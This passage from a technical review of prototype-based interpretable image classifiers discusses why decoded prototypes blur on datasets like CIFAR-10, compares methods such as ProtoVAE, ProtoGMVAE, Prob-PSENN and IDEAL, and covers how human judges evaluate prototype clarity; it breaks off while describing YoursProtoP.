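The first layer works as before, with an encoder and 20 prototypes. A small network then compresses the list of distances to these prototypes into a shorter vector, and the second layer compares this vector with its own prototypes. A prototype in the second layer therefore stands for a pattern of distances, such as "close to the first prototype of an 8, fairly close to the prototype of a 9 and far from the rest". The third and fourth layers repeat the process, and the distances to the last layer's prototypes determine the label.

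To display a deep prototype, the network must undo these steps. A decoder turns the prototype into a list of distances to the prototypes one layer down. An algorithm then looks for the point at those distances, much as a GPS receiver finds its position. Suppose the earlier layer has prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the decoder gives squared distances of 2, 10 and 10. The only point that fits is (1, 1). If no point fits all the distances, the algorithm chooses the one with the smallest error. This repeats until the first layer, where an ordinary decoder draws the image.

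The network classified 98.05 percent of the test images correctly. The first layer's prototypes are clear digits. In the second layer they lose detail but keep a rough outline, and by the third and fourth layers they are almost indistinguishable, with slight differences in brightness. Li and colleagues got sharp prototypes from the same images, so simple data doesn't guarantee clear ones. The most likely cause is that each layer combines several prototypes from the layer before, as García-Cuesta and colleagues suggest. Errors in the reconstructed distances could also build up over three rounds, so the deep prototypes may look worse in the pictures than they are.

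García-Cuesta and colleagues nevertheless describe the last layer as coherent and specific to classes. Their evidence is a score that converts each prototype's weights into class probabilities. It is 1 if every prototype has all its probability on a single class and 0 if every prototype's probability is spread equally over all classes. The network scored 0.26, which is much closer to an equal spread than to one class per prototype. The score also depends on the size of the weights. With two classes, a prototype with weights of −1 and 0 scores 0.16, while one with weights of −5 and 0 scores 0.94. But multiplying all the last-layer weights by five would leave every predicted label the same.

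In a second experiment, the researchers copied the deepest prototypes into a network with only one layer, fixed them, and trained the rest of the network around them. This network was about as accurate as the original. They then repeated the experiment with random vectors as prototypes, and again got similar accuracy and sharp digits. Evidently, almost any set of points can become clear prototypes when the encoder and decoder can adapt to them, so a sharp picture is not evidence that training found a meaningful position for the prototype.

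### A clear 0 that counts against 0

The paper's subtitle, *Can a 1 Look like a 0?*, refers to a third experiment with two classes, 0 for images of the digit 0 and 1 for all other digits. A four-layer network with four prototypes in its last layer classified 99.48 percent of the test images correctly. Two of the prototypes looked like shapeless clouds. When García-Cuesta and colleagues transferred all four prototypes to a single-layer network, accuracy rose to 99.83 percent.

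One prototype in the single-layer network decodes to an obvious 0, and the 12 test images nearest to it are all well-formed 0s. But its weights give it a 66 percent vote for the class of other digits. In this kind of network, the weights multiply distances, so each unit of squared distance from the prototype adds about 0.66 points to the score for 0 relative to the other class. The less an image resembles this 0, the more the prototype raises its score for 0, by about 2 points at a squared distance of 3. The network still labels almost every image correctly because the other prototypes outweigh this one.

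This failure is more serious than blur because viewers can see that a cloudy prototype is unclear and will probably ignore it, but they have no reason to doubt a clean picture of a 0. García-Cuesta and colleagues say the example is representative of other cases they examined, but they don't give a count and used only MNIST.

For future work, they propose training constraints that force a prototype's appearance to agree with its function, a different number of prototypes, and tools that search a trained network for contradictions. An engineer can already run a simple version of this search by giving the prototype's vector to the classifier as if it were an encoded image and comparing the predicted class with the one that the prototype's weights favour. In this example, the classifier would probably label the vector as 0, like its 12 nearest neighbours, which would reveal the contradiction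 with the weights.

Fixing the weights in advance is a more thorough solution. In the simplest version of Li and colleagues' network, which has one prototype per class, an image's distance from a prototype lowers only the score of that prototype's class, so a prototype for 0 can't support any other digit. But one prototype then has to represent the whole class.

### One distribution for each class

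Vadillo and colleagues avoid this drawback by replacing each class's single prototype with a Gaussian distribution. Their network, Prob-PSENN, keeps the fixed weights. To classify an image, it randomly draws a prototype for every class and computes the probabilities. It repeats this many times and averages the results. To explain the prediction, it can decode the samples closest to the image, the closest samples from other classes, and distant samples that show other forms of the predicted class.

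In one example, the input digit could be a 4 or a 9. Its distances to the sampled 4s and to the sampled 9s overlap heavily, and the nearest samples of both classes look like it, so the viewer can see why the classification is uncertain.

Prob-PSENN scored 99.4 percent on MNIST and 92.0 percent on Fashion-MNIST, almost the same as a version of the same architecture with fixed prototypes. Vadillo and colleagues judge its samples to be much more diverse than the prototypes of Li and colleagues' network. This is partly because Prob-PSENN can draw any number of different pictures from a distribution, while Li and colleagues' network has a fixed set.

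Prob-PSENN can also reject images that are unusually far from the prototypes of their predicted class. With the threshold set so that about 5 percent of training images would exceed it, 6.8 percent of test images exceeded it on MNIST and 17.5 percent on Fashion-MNIST. New clothes therefore fall outside the range of the prototypes much more often than new digits do, even if samples from both sets look good. After these images were rejected, accuracy on the rest was 99.9 percent for MNIST and 97.3 percent for Fashion-MNIST.

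Sample quality depended on the type of autoencoder as well as on the images. An ordinary autoencoder, used instead of a variational one, produced good samples in a 10-dimensional latent space but worse ones in a 40-dimensional space. On Fashion-MNIST with 40 dimensions, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, too little to indicate the decline in sample quality.

Vadillo and colleagues show prototypes for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, the Japanese characters of K-MNIST and the letters and digits of E-MNIST, but not for CIFAR-10. They chose their main datasets because these offer "a clear and coherent notion of prototypes", which makes the results easier to judge. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it means that the good samples come from the images most likely to produce them. They also had difficulty modeling prototype distributions in very high-dimensional latent spaces, and list scaling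 up to such spaces as future work.

### When the labels are too coarse

*ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the encoded images of all classes together. Each Gaussian is a prototype, and the decoder turns its mean into an image. The model doesn't assign prototypes to classes in advance. The network estimates how likely an image is to come from each Gaussian, and a final layer learns to predict the class from these probabilities.

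The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of ProtoVAE and PanVAE, a related network that spreads out its prototypes by making them enclose a large volume.

| Dataset | ProtoVAE | PanVAE | ProtoGMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| SVHN | 92.2 | 91.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 82.0 |

Blanchard and colleagues accept lower accuracy in exchange for prototypes that they consider more interpretable. The loss is small on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but more than two points on CIFAR-10. Their pictures of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST prototypes therefore come from the datasets where accuracy falls least.

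On Fashion-MNIST, the ProtoGMVAE paper reports that nearly all of the network's 100 prototypes are clear and that its T-shirt prototypes cover a full range of shades. In a two-dimensional plot of the latent space, ProtoVAE's prototypes are clustered in a few areas, while ProtoGMVAE's are spread across the images. Such plots distort distances, so they are only rough evidence. Gautam and colleagues had earlier praised the variety of ProtoVAE's prototypes on the same dataset. Each group prefers its own network, and there is no way to decide between them without a shared test of clarity.

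The clearest result comes from an imbalanced version of MNIST labelled only "odd" and "even". Most of ProtoVAE's prototypes turned into abstract shapes, although the same network produces readable digits when trained on all ten labels. ProtoGMVAE's prototypes still included every digit. A likely reason is that ProtoVAE's KL term pulls prototypes towards the middle of each class. The middle of a class of 4s is probably another 4, but the middle of a class that mixes 0s, 2s, 4s, 6s and 8s may not be a digit.

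## Why clarity differs between datasets and how to compare them fairly

ProtoVAE's abstract shapes for "odd" and "even" digits show that even simple images can produce unclear prototypes when the images that share a prototype differ too much from one another. Such variation could explain much of the blur on CIFAR-10, but so could a weak decoder or a latent space that groups photographs by something people don't notice.

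### Why squared error produces averages

Suppose each image is a row of four pixels, and the encoder gives two training images, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), the same vector. The decoder then has to draw one picture for both. If it draws the first image, the squared error is 0 for that image and 2 for the other, an average of 1. If it draws their average, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), the error is 0.5 for each. Training therefore favours the average, which has two faint marks, although a person would find either original, with its single strong mark, easier to read.

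Averaging works much better when the images are aligned. The average of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), with an error of 0.02 for each image. This average looks like one mark in roughly the right place, just as the average of two 1s with slightly different slants still looks like a 1.

For any group of $n$ images $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$, and any picture $p$ that the decoder might draw,

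$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - p\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{x} - p\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right measures how varied the group is, and the decoder can't change it. The second is zero only if the decoder draws the average. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same result for variational autoencoders. The best picture for a latent vector is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely the encoder is to map each one to that vector.

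Averaging can blur digits too. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) illustrates this with a network that compresses each MNIST image into two numbers, so few that many different digits have to share nearly the same code.

If the encoder gives the two images in the misaligned pair different vectors, a second prototype removes the error completely, because each prototype can then decode to one image. For the aligned pair, a second prototype removes an error of only 0.02. Extra prototypes should therefore help most in classes whose images differ a lot.

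Squared error also penalizes a decoder only slightly for missing fine detail in photographs. According to *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023), broad areas of light and dark contain most of the signal in natural images, so they dominate the reconstruction error. Suppose a cat's whiskers cover 10 of the 1,024 pixels in a greyscale photograph. Getting those pixels wrong by 0.5 each adds 2.5 to the error, while getting the brightness of the whole photograph wrong by 0.1 adds 10.2. On MNIST the background is uniformly black and easy to reproduce, so most of the error comes from the strokes, which are what a viewer needs to see.

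### Pose, colour and background

Photographs within a CIFAR-10 class differ in several ways, and some of these differences blur their average more than others. Differences in pose probably blur it most because they move the object's edges. If half the cars in a group face left and half face right, the average has a faint bonnet at each end, like the two faint marks in the four-pixel example.

Averaging colours can leave the shape intact. A red car and a blue car in the same position average to a purple shape that still looks like a car, though neither car is purple. The prototypes that Li and colleagues trained on rendered cars likewise had one average colour and a recognisable viewing angle.

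Varied backgrounds can help when the object stays in the same place, because the surroundings average to a dull, even tone and the object stands out. This probably happens with the neighbouring digits in SVHN. But when the object also moves around the frame, its edges mix with the background and both become unclear.

These differences multiply, so a class with five common viewing angles, four colours and three kinds of background has 60 combinations, and ten prototypes would have to cover six each on average. An encoder can reduce the number by ignoring colour, for instance, but then the decoder has to average over colour. A handwritten 4 also varies in slant, thickness and whether the top is open, but most of these changes move the strokes only a little.

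### More prototypes in ProtoVAE

In the supplement to the ProtoVAE paper, Gautam and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 with 3, 5 and 20 prototypes per class to test whether more prototypes make the pictures clearer. They called the prototypes degenerate when there were three per class, and found it hard to guess that the automobile prototypes showed cars. With 20 per class, the pictures were less blurry and showed cars from more angles, and the dog and horse prototypes also improved.

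Raising the number of prototypes from 3 to 20 also made the cats, dogs, frogs and grapes in QuickDraw sharper, and the dog prototypes included both front and side views. Variety in pose and drawing style can evidently cause blur even without a photographic background or colour, since these drawings have neither.

Both results fit the averaging explanation, but the researchers trained a new network for each setting, so the encoder and decoder could have changed along with the number of images behind each prototype. They also showed only the first ten of the 20 prototypes and judged the sharpness themselves. A cleaner test would freeze one trained encoder and decoder, run k-means on the latent vectors of each class with different numbers of clusters, and decode the cluster centres. Any improvement in sharpness would then come from the smaller clusters.

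### More weight on reconstruction

Gautam and colleagues varied the weight of the reconstruction error in ProtoVAE's loss. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 10 made the prototypes less blurry, with cars in different colours and orientations and more detailed airplanes, horses and trucks. On QuickDraw they tried weights up to 100, and at 100 the cats had clear outlines and whiskers. The images were the same at every weight, so their variety can't be the only cause of the blur.

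In a variational autoencoder, weighting the squared error by $w$ is equivalent to assuming that each pixel differs from the decoder's picture by random noise with variance $1/(2w)$. Gautam and colleagues scaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1. A weight of 0.1 implies noise with a standard deviation of 2.24, which is larger than that whole range, while a weight of 10 implies a standard deviation of 0.22. Training with the lower weight therefore penalizes the network only slightly for missing subtle details.

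A higher reconstruction weight also pushes the encoder to keep images apart. ProtoVAE's KL term pulls the width of each encoded image toward 1, and its orthonormality term pushes the prototypes of a class toward a spacing of about 1.41. If there were only two images, each with a width of 1 and centred on prototypes this far apart, the best picture for the first prototype would be a blend of 73 percent the first image and 27 percent the second. Narrowing the widths to 0.5 would cut the second image's share to about 2 percent. This increases the KL term, but when the reconstruction weight is high, the better reconstruction can outweigh the increase.

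Sharpening the pictures may reduce accuracy. With a ResNet-18 encoder and a weight of 10, ProtoVAE classified 91.2 percent of the SVHN test images correctly, against an average of 92.2 percent at the ordinary weight. Gautam and colleagues report the 91.2 percent figure for a single network and give no accuracy for the CIFAR-10 networks with different weights, so the size of any trade-off there is unknown.

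A network can reconstruct images sharply and still produce blurry prototypes. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) distinguishes networks that reconstruct images poorly from networks that reconstruct them well but produce blurry images when decoding other points in latent space. A ProtoVAE prototype is one of these other points, because no training image has to map to it. An engineer who raises the reconstruction weight should therefore check the decoded prototypes as well as the reconstructed images.

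### Three causes that can look the same

The formula for squared error helps to distinguish a poor decoder from a varied class. For each prototype, an engineer can collect the closest training images and average their pixels. Suppose the group is the two misaligned images and the decoder outputs (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). The average squared error is 0.54, of which 0.5 comes from variety within the group and 0.04 from the difference between the decoder's output and the group's average. If the groups stay the same, a better decoder could remove only the 0.04.

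Someone still has to look at the pictures, because a prototype can become clearer when it departs from the average. For example, if the decoder drew (1, 0, 0, 0), the second term would rise to 0.5, even though the picture would be a sharp copy of one image.

The formula also doesn't show why the images in a group differ. They may differ because the class is varied and the network has too few prototypes, or because the encoder has grouped them by a feature that people wouldn't choose. For example, an encoder might group car photographs by their amount of fine texture. Each group would then contain cars at every angle, so its average would be blurred no matter how good the decoder was.

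Grouping some photographs by hand can distinguish these cases. If a person picks out left-facing cars of about the same size, and their average is a recognisable car, the class contains groups that would make clear prototypes. If the encoder's groups with the same number of photographs still average to a blur, the way it organises the class is at least part of the problem. Adding prototypes might then help slowly, but a different encoder could help more.

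Displaying real photographs avoids the blur, but viewers may still not see what the photographs in a group have in common. This is one form of the semantic gap.

### What a stronger pretrained encoder changes

Researchers can now select prototypes in the latent space of an encoder already trained on a very large image collection. Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023) tested this approach in *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, which introduced the IDEAL framework. Like KMEx, IDEAL can cluster the training images of each class and give a new image the class of the nearest prototype. The paper names IG-3.6B, a collection of 3.6 billion Instagram images, among the datasets used to train such encoders.

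Angelov and colleagues revised the paper in 2025 under the title *IDEAL*. The table shows the paper's accuracy results on CIFAR-10 in percent. A frozen encoder keeps its original pretraining, while a fine-tuned one was trained further on CIFAR-10 labels. The first three encoders used 12 prototypes per class, and ViT, a vision transformer, used 500.

| Encoder | Frozen, random images | Frozen, k-means centres | Fine-tuned, random images | Fine-tuned, k-means centres |
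|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50.1 | 74.5 | 87.5 | 92.2 |
| ResNet50 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| ResNet101 | 78.1 | 90.2 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| ViT | 93.2 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

K-means prototypes with the frozen ViT come within three percentage points of the fine-tuned ViT's accuracy of 98.5 percent. CIFAR-10 classes can therefore form well-separated groups even in a latent space that wasn't trained on them. The comparison with VGG-16 doesn't show which property of the encoder matters, because the ViT differs in both architecture and pretraining and also had far more prototypes.

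The number of prototypes had a much smaller effect. With a frozen ResNet101, accuracy rose from 89.3 percent at five prototypes per class to 91.7 percent at 500. ProtoVAE's pictures changed visibly between 3 and 20 prototypes, so the point where accuracy levels off isn't a good guide to how many prototypes a viewer needs.

Using real images as prototypes reduced accuracy. For the frozen ViT, replacing each k-means centre with the nearest training image lowered accuracy from 95.6 to 94.0 percent. Angelov and colleagues recovered most of the loss by taking a vote among the nine nearest images, which gave 95.3 percent, but a viewer then has to consider nine images for each decision.

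### When random prototypes work as well

After fine-tuning, randomly chosen training images worked as well as k-means centres with the two ResNets and ViT. With VGG-16, however, random selection was almost five points worse at 12 prototypes per class. This contradicts Angelov and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of prototypes makes no significant difference in fine-tuned models.

Where the conclusion holds, the explanation is weaker, because fine-tuning has apparently moved the images of each class so close together in the latent space that almost any of them can represent the class. A picture of a particular ship then shows that the network has recognised a ship, but the choice of ship adds little information. High accuracy in this space is not evidence that the prototypes stand for different poses or types.

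Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also seems to erase distinctions that its ten labels don't require. When Angelov and colleagues classified CIFAR-100 using k-means prototypes, accuracy was 79.1 percent with the frozen ViT and 73.5 percent with the ViT they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Losing such distinctions may make it harder to separate variants within a class, so the frozen encoder is worth trying first for finding varied prototypes, even though it is somewhat less accurate on CIFAR-10.

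### Birds marked with coloured squares

A stronger encoder might also be less likely to organise its latent space around an accidental clue. Angelov and colleagues tested this on a version of CUB in which the training photographs of three of five selected species contained coloured squares, such as a blue square in every photograph of a crested auklet. The test photographs had no squares, so a network that relied on them would make mistakes.

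The table gives F1 scores in percent. The F1 score combines the share of a network's predictions for a class that are right with the share of the class's images that it finds.

| Prototypes | Encoder | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means centres | Frozen | 78.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| K-means centres | Fine-tuned | 73.2 | 67.2 | 66.6 |
| Nearest real images | Frozen | 64.1 | 67.7 | 82.9 |
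| Nearest real images | Fine-tuned | 71.0 | 69.0 | 74.0 |

With centres as prototypes, the frozen encoders did better than the fine-tuned ones in all three cases. Angelov and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives "consistently inferior performance" on such data. But with real images as prototypes, fine-tuning helped VGG-16 and made little difference to ResNet-50, so the advantage of freezing is clear only for ViT.

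The squares lowered even the frozen ViT's score. With centres as prototypes, it fell ten points from the 90.7 percent it reached when the training photographs were unmarked. The fine-tuned version lost 26 points.

In one example, the frozen ViT correctly identified a black-footed albatross, and two of the three prototypes shown as most similar belonged to that species. The fine-tuned ViT matched the bird to three sooty albatrosses, a species whose training photographs had no squares. A viewer who compared only the birds might attribute the match to the resemblance between the two species and not consider the squares.

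### What IDEAL leaves untested

IDEAL measures accuracy, but its evidence about explanations consists of examples. In one, the three prototypes nearest to a CIFAR-10 ship are also ships, at distances of 28.1, 28.3 and 28.7, while the least similar prototypes are a bird, a deer and a horse, at about 53. Sensible matches like this are expected because IDEAL gives each image the label of its nearest prototype, and any accurate classifier that does so will usually match a ship with another ship.

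Angelov and colleagues also suggest that misclassified images tend to be farther from their nearest prototype. In three pairs of examples, the distance to the nearest prototype was 22 to 28 for the correct predictions and 34 to 37 for the wrong ones. A large distance could be a warning sign of a wrong prediction, but someone would need to check this on a whole test set.

No one was asked to say what the prototypes had in common or to predict the network's decisions from them. Angelov and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They say the similarity measure behind most prototype methods is still uninterpretable, and treat this as a separate open problem.

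Some evidence suggests that stronger encoders don't automatically help. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to click where a feature of a network would respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, participants scored 86 for a vision transformer trained with labels but 71 for DINOv2, a widely used encoder trained without them. Scores did not correlate significantly with the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet, though with only six encoders the test could have missed a moderate correlation. The study also used individual features instead of prototypes. The result is still a good reason to test people's understanding separately when changing the encoder.

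### What else differs in published comparisons

ProtoVAE decodes its prototypes into images on all of these datasets, but Gautam and colleagues chose settings to suit each dataset, and several of those settings could affect the images.

| Setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes per class | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Numbers in the latent vector | 256 | 256 | 512 | 512 |
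| Pixel values per latent number | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Convolutional layers in the encoder | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Passes through the training images | 10 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Random changes to training images | None | None | None | Crops, mirroring, colour |

Some of these differences favour CIFAR-10. It had twice as many prototypes per class as MNIST and over three times as many passes through the data, yet its prototypes were blurrier. Giving both datasets five prototypes per class would probably widen the gap in clarity.

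The latent vector is longer for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, but CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values, so each latent number has to represent about twice as many. This alone probably can't explain why the CIFAR-10 prototypes are blurry, because SVHN has the same ratio and its prototypes are readable, although it also had a deeper encoder.

The random changes to training images may be the most serious problem. For CIFAR-10, Gautam and colleagues mirrored images with a probability of one half and randomly altered their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Mirroring turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives the misaligned pair from the averaging example. A car that faces left can also appear facing right, and its colour can change from one pass to the next. These changes help a classifier generalise, but they add variety to classes that were already the most varied.

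The KMEx experiments use five prototypes per class on all three datasets, which makes comparisons of accuracy fairer, but not comparisons of clarity. KMEx shows a CIFAR-10 prototype as a training photograph, while ProtoVAE shows a decoded image, so a difference in clarity may reflect how the prototypes are displayed as well as how they are learned.

### A fairer comparison

A fair test starts by giving all the datasets the same format. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images can be padded to 32×32 pixels, with the grey values copied into three colour channels. The researcher should then use the same encoder and decoder architecture, pretraining, latent size, loss weights, number of prototypes and number of training images per class for every dataset, and switch off mirroring and colour changes. Training every network for the same number of passes through the training data would be unfair to the harder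 images, so it is better to train each network until its reconstruction error on held-out images stops improving.

A photograph contains more information than a digit, so identical settings don't make the task equally hard. The researcher should repeat the comparison with several latent vector lengths and several numbers of prototypes, such as 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. If the gap in clarity between the datasets narrows as the latent vector gets longer, a short latent vector was part of the problem.

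Altering the images within a dataset is a stronger test of which properties affect clarity than comparing two datasets that differ in many ways. Shifting MNIST digits by up to eight pixels adds variety in position, and placing them on patches of photographs adds backgrounds. Converting CIFAR-10 to greyscale, or keeping only cars of one size and angle, makes it simpler. If shifted digits become as unclear as CIFAR-10 objects while digits on photographic backgrounds remain readable, alignment affects clarity more than background does.

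Several controls are needed to interpret the prototypes:

- **Random photographs of the class.** Some CIFAR-10 originals are hard to recognise, so they show how clear any prototype of that class could reasonably be.
- **Reconstructions of the same photographs.** Any loss of clarity here comes from the encoder and decoder, before prototypes are involved.
- **Class means.** The average of all the pixels in a class shows what simple averaging produces. A learned prototype that is no clearer than this has added little for the viewer.
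- **Group means.** The average of the images nearest to a prototype shows how much of its blur comes from the variety in that group.
- **Random and shuffled prototypes.** Replacing the prototypes with random vectors, or exchanging them between classes, shows whether the classifier needs them to be in particular places.

*What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) tested prototypes with a large frozen encoder and found that the real ones beat random or shuffled versions by at most one percentage point. Its cleanest comparison used the same random seed for all three versions, which keeps chance differences in training from obscuring such a small effect. A comparison of datasets should also match its seeds and use at least five.

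The results should include accuracy, but accuracy can't replace a measure of clarity. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition between OPAL's prototypes and the step that keeps each prototype's highest value, accuracy on CUB stayed the same, but the prototypes became markedly less consistent and stable.

People should judge the pictures without knowing the dataset, method or class, and the researcher should choose the prototypes at random instead of picking good examples. The test should also include random photographs as a control, because people can score above chance without learning anything from the pictures they are meant to use. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative images in an earlier test with nearly uninformative ones, participants were still right 60 percent of the time for one network and 54 percent for another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

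The next table lists the results that would support or weaken each explanation. More than one can be true of the same dataset.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder is too weak | A larger decoder, trained on the same frozen encoder, sharpens both reconstructions and prototypes | Reconstructions are already clear while prototypes are blurred |
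| The latent vector lacks detail | Larger decoders stop helping, but a longer vector or a higher reconstruction weight does help | A larger decoder recovers the missing detail from the same vectors |
| The class is too varied | Reconstructions are clear, and prototypes become clearer as the groups get smaller | Prototypes stay blurred even when the images are closely aligned |
| The encoder groups images by features people don't name | Groups chosen by hand give clear averages, but the encoder's groups of the same size don't | People can name what the encoder's groups share, and do so better than for random photographs of the class |

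## Measuring prototype clarity with people and automatic scores

Most judgements about the clarity of prototypes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from researchers looking at their own pictures. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) instead showed images from all three sets to 400 outside judges and asked the same questions about each. These were ordinary training images that the researchers had ranked by how typical they are, not prototypes taken from a latent space. So the study can show whether people agree about good and bad examples, but it can't test decoders, projection or learned similarity.

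### Five scores for typicality

Carlini and colleagues ranked the images with five scores, each based on a different idea of what makes an example typical.

Adversarial robustness is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that makes a classifier change its label. A typical image should need a larger change than an unusual one.

Holdout retraining compares a network's output for an image before and after extra training. The network first trains on a set that includes the image, then continues at a lower learning rate on a separate set that doesn't. If many other images resemble this one, the output should hardly change.

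Ensemble agreement uses $N$ networks of different sizes, trained on different subsets of the data. For an image $x$, it averages the difference between the networks' outputs $f_i(x)$ over all pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{JS}\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two networks give identical probabilities. A low average means that the image is typical.

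Model confidence is the highest probability that each network gives to any class, averaged over the networks. It doesn't depend on which class that is, so if one network gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9), the average confidence is 0.9 even though the networks favor different classes.

An image's privacy score is the strongest privacy setting at which networks trained with differential privacy still classify it correctly and reliably. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single training image and adds noise, so a network can't memorise rare cases.

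The five scores correlate strongly on all three datasets, but the cases where they disagree are informative. For example, networks label the 1s in MNIST with very high confidence, yet a small change to the pixels can often turn a 1 into another digit.

Carlini and colleagues used such disagreements to separate two kinds of unusual image. The networks confidently classify some Fashion-MNIST "shirts" that look like dresses or shorts, but these images rank low on robustness and privacy, which suggests that the networks memorised them as exceptions. The 1s with serifs in MNIST rank low on privacy but fairly high on the other scores, so they form a small, genuine variant of the digit. A method such as MMD-critic could select both kinds of image as criticisms, but an engineer would probably want a prototype only for the serif 1s, not for a dress mislabelled as a shirt.

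### What the 400 judges chose

Each judge saw nine random images of one class in a 3×3 grid, under the class name, and clicked on one of them. Some judges always chose the best image and others always chose the worst. Carlini and colleagues recruited the judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and removed the few who failed questions with known answers. The form for airplanes has 30 screens. If every judge completed 30, they made 12,000 choices and saw 108,000 images, which fits the paper's total of over 100,000.

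Judges had to pick an image that didn't show the named class or, if every image showed it, the one in which it was "hardest to tell what it is". The second criterion measures clarity more than typicality, since an unusual airplane can still be easy to recognise.

On MNIST, 25 percent of the images people chose as worst were in the lowest tenth of the robustness ranking, compared with the 10 percent expected from random choices. Perfect agreement with the ranking would give 61 percent, because only 61 percent of grids of nine random images include at least one from the lowest tenth ($1-0.9^9$). Robustness therefore predicts people's choices better than chance but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

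On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, judges mostly chose low-ranked images as the worst and higher-ranked ones as the best for all five scores.

The low-ranked images differ considerably across the three datasets. On MNIST, a network trained on only the 5,000 least robust images classified nearly 99 percent of the test images correctly, so most of those images must still be usable digits. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, many low-ranked images are ambiguous and several have the wrong label. For CIFAR-10, the best set of 5,000 training images started at the 60th percentile of the ranking and gave an accuracy of 77 percent. Images from the middle of the ranking also worked best for Fashion-MNIST.

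This affects displays that use training images as prototypes. An odd-looking MNIST prototype is probably untidy handwriting, but an odd-looking shirt may be a T-shirt or a dress, so the engineer should check its label before drawing conclusions about the latent space.

The study doesn't show that digits are clearer than photographs. Every grid contained images from one class and one dataset, so a judge had to name a worst image even if all nine were clear. The worst image of a 7 in one grid could easily be more recognisable than the best image of a cat in another.

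### Why "best" is a harder question than "worst"

In a side study, 50 people saw the same grids. Their agreement was 80 percent on the worst image and 27 percent on the best, compared with 11 percent for random choices. The 11 percent baseline is right if agreement means the chance that two people pick the same image. If it means the share of votes for the most popular image, 50 people choosing at random would reach about 18 percent, and the result for the best image would be even closer to chance.

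The difference makes sense because a grid may contain one smudged digit and eight good ones. People can agree on the smudged digit but have no strong reason to prefer any of the others. A researcher who asks for the single best prototype of a class may therefore get a near-random answer even when all the prototypes are clear.

How well a prototype represents a class may also depend on the other prototypes shown with it. In *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), adults chose one to three examples to teach someone an unfamiliar visual category. Selection methods that considered how well the whole set represented the category matched these choices better than methods that looked for typical examples one at a time or considered only diversity. The categories varied along a single dimension, unlike photographs of cats, but the result is a reason to test sets of prototypes as well as individual ones.

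### Testing prototypes from trained networks

Researchers who test prototype networks with people need to ask about how a prototype matches the input as well as about the prototype picture itself, as Davoodi and colleagues did. In 2022, Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues introduced HIVE, a framework for evaluating visual explanations with people. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues cite HIVE in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) when they write that users often struggle to identify what a prototype means because the underlying concept is vague.

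In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) propose four requirements for part prototypes. Each prototype should show something a person can identify, differ in meaning from the others, stay the same when the object moves or turns, and matter to the task. They apply these requirements to ProtoPNet on CUB and ImageNet-30, a set of 30 distinct ImageNet classes.

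ProtoPNet classified 97.0 percent of the ImageNet-30 images correctly, but its prototypes often failed the requirements. A prototype showing the skis of a snowmobile matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles in other photographs. On CUB, five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck. When the researchers cropped a test photograph to the grebe's head, two of the three most similar prototypes belonged to other species.

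The researchers found these examples by inspection. They also ran a user study and concluded that people didn't consider many of the learned prototypes useful. High accuracy on distinct, everyday classes evidently doesn't produce clear part prototypes, so CUB's obscure species can't be the only reason viewers struggle.

Replacing ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity map with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) didn't reliably make prototypes clearer. For the red-breasted merganser, PRP highlighted the beak while the original patch showed the back of the head, so a viewer who saw both could plausibly name the prototype after either part.

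### YoursProtoP: letting users split a prototype

Michalski and colleagues asked people to help repair unclear prototypes. Their method, YoursProtoP, starts with a trained PIP-Net and looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches form at least two visibly different groups, such as heads and wings.

The method finds candidates for splitting automatically. It links patches with similar latent vectors, then looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype with two such groups is a candidate, and the candidates whose groups differ most come first.

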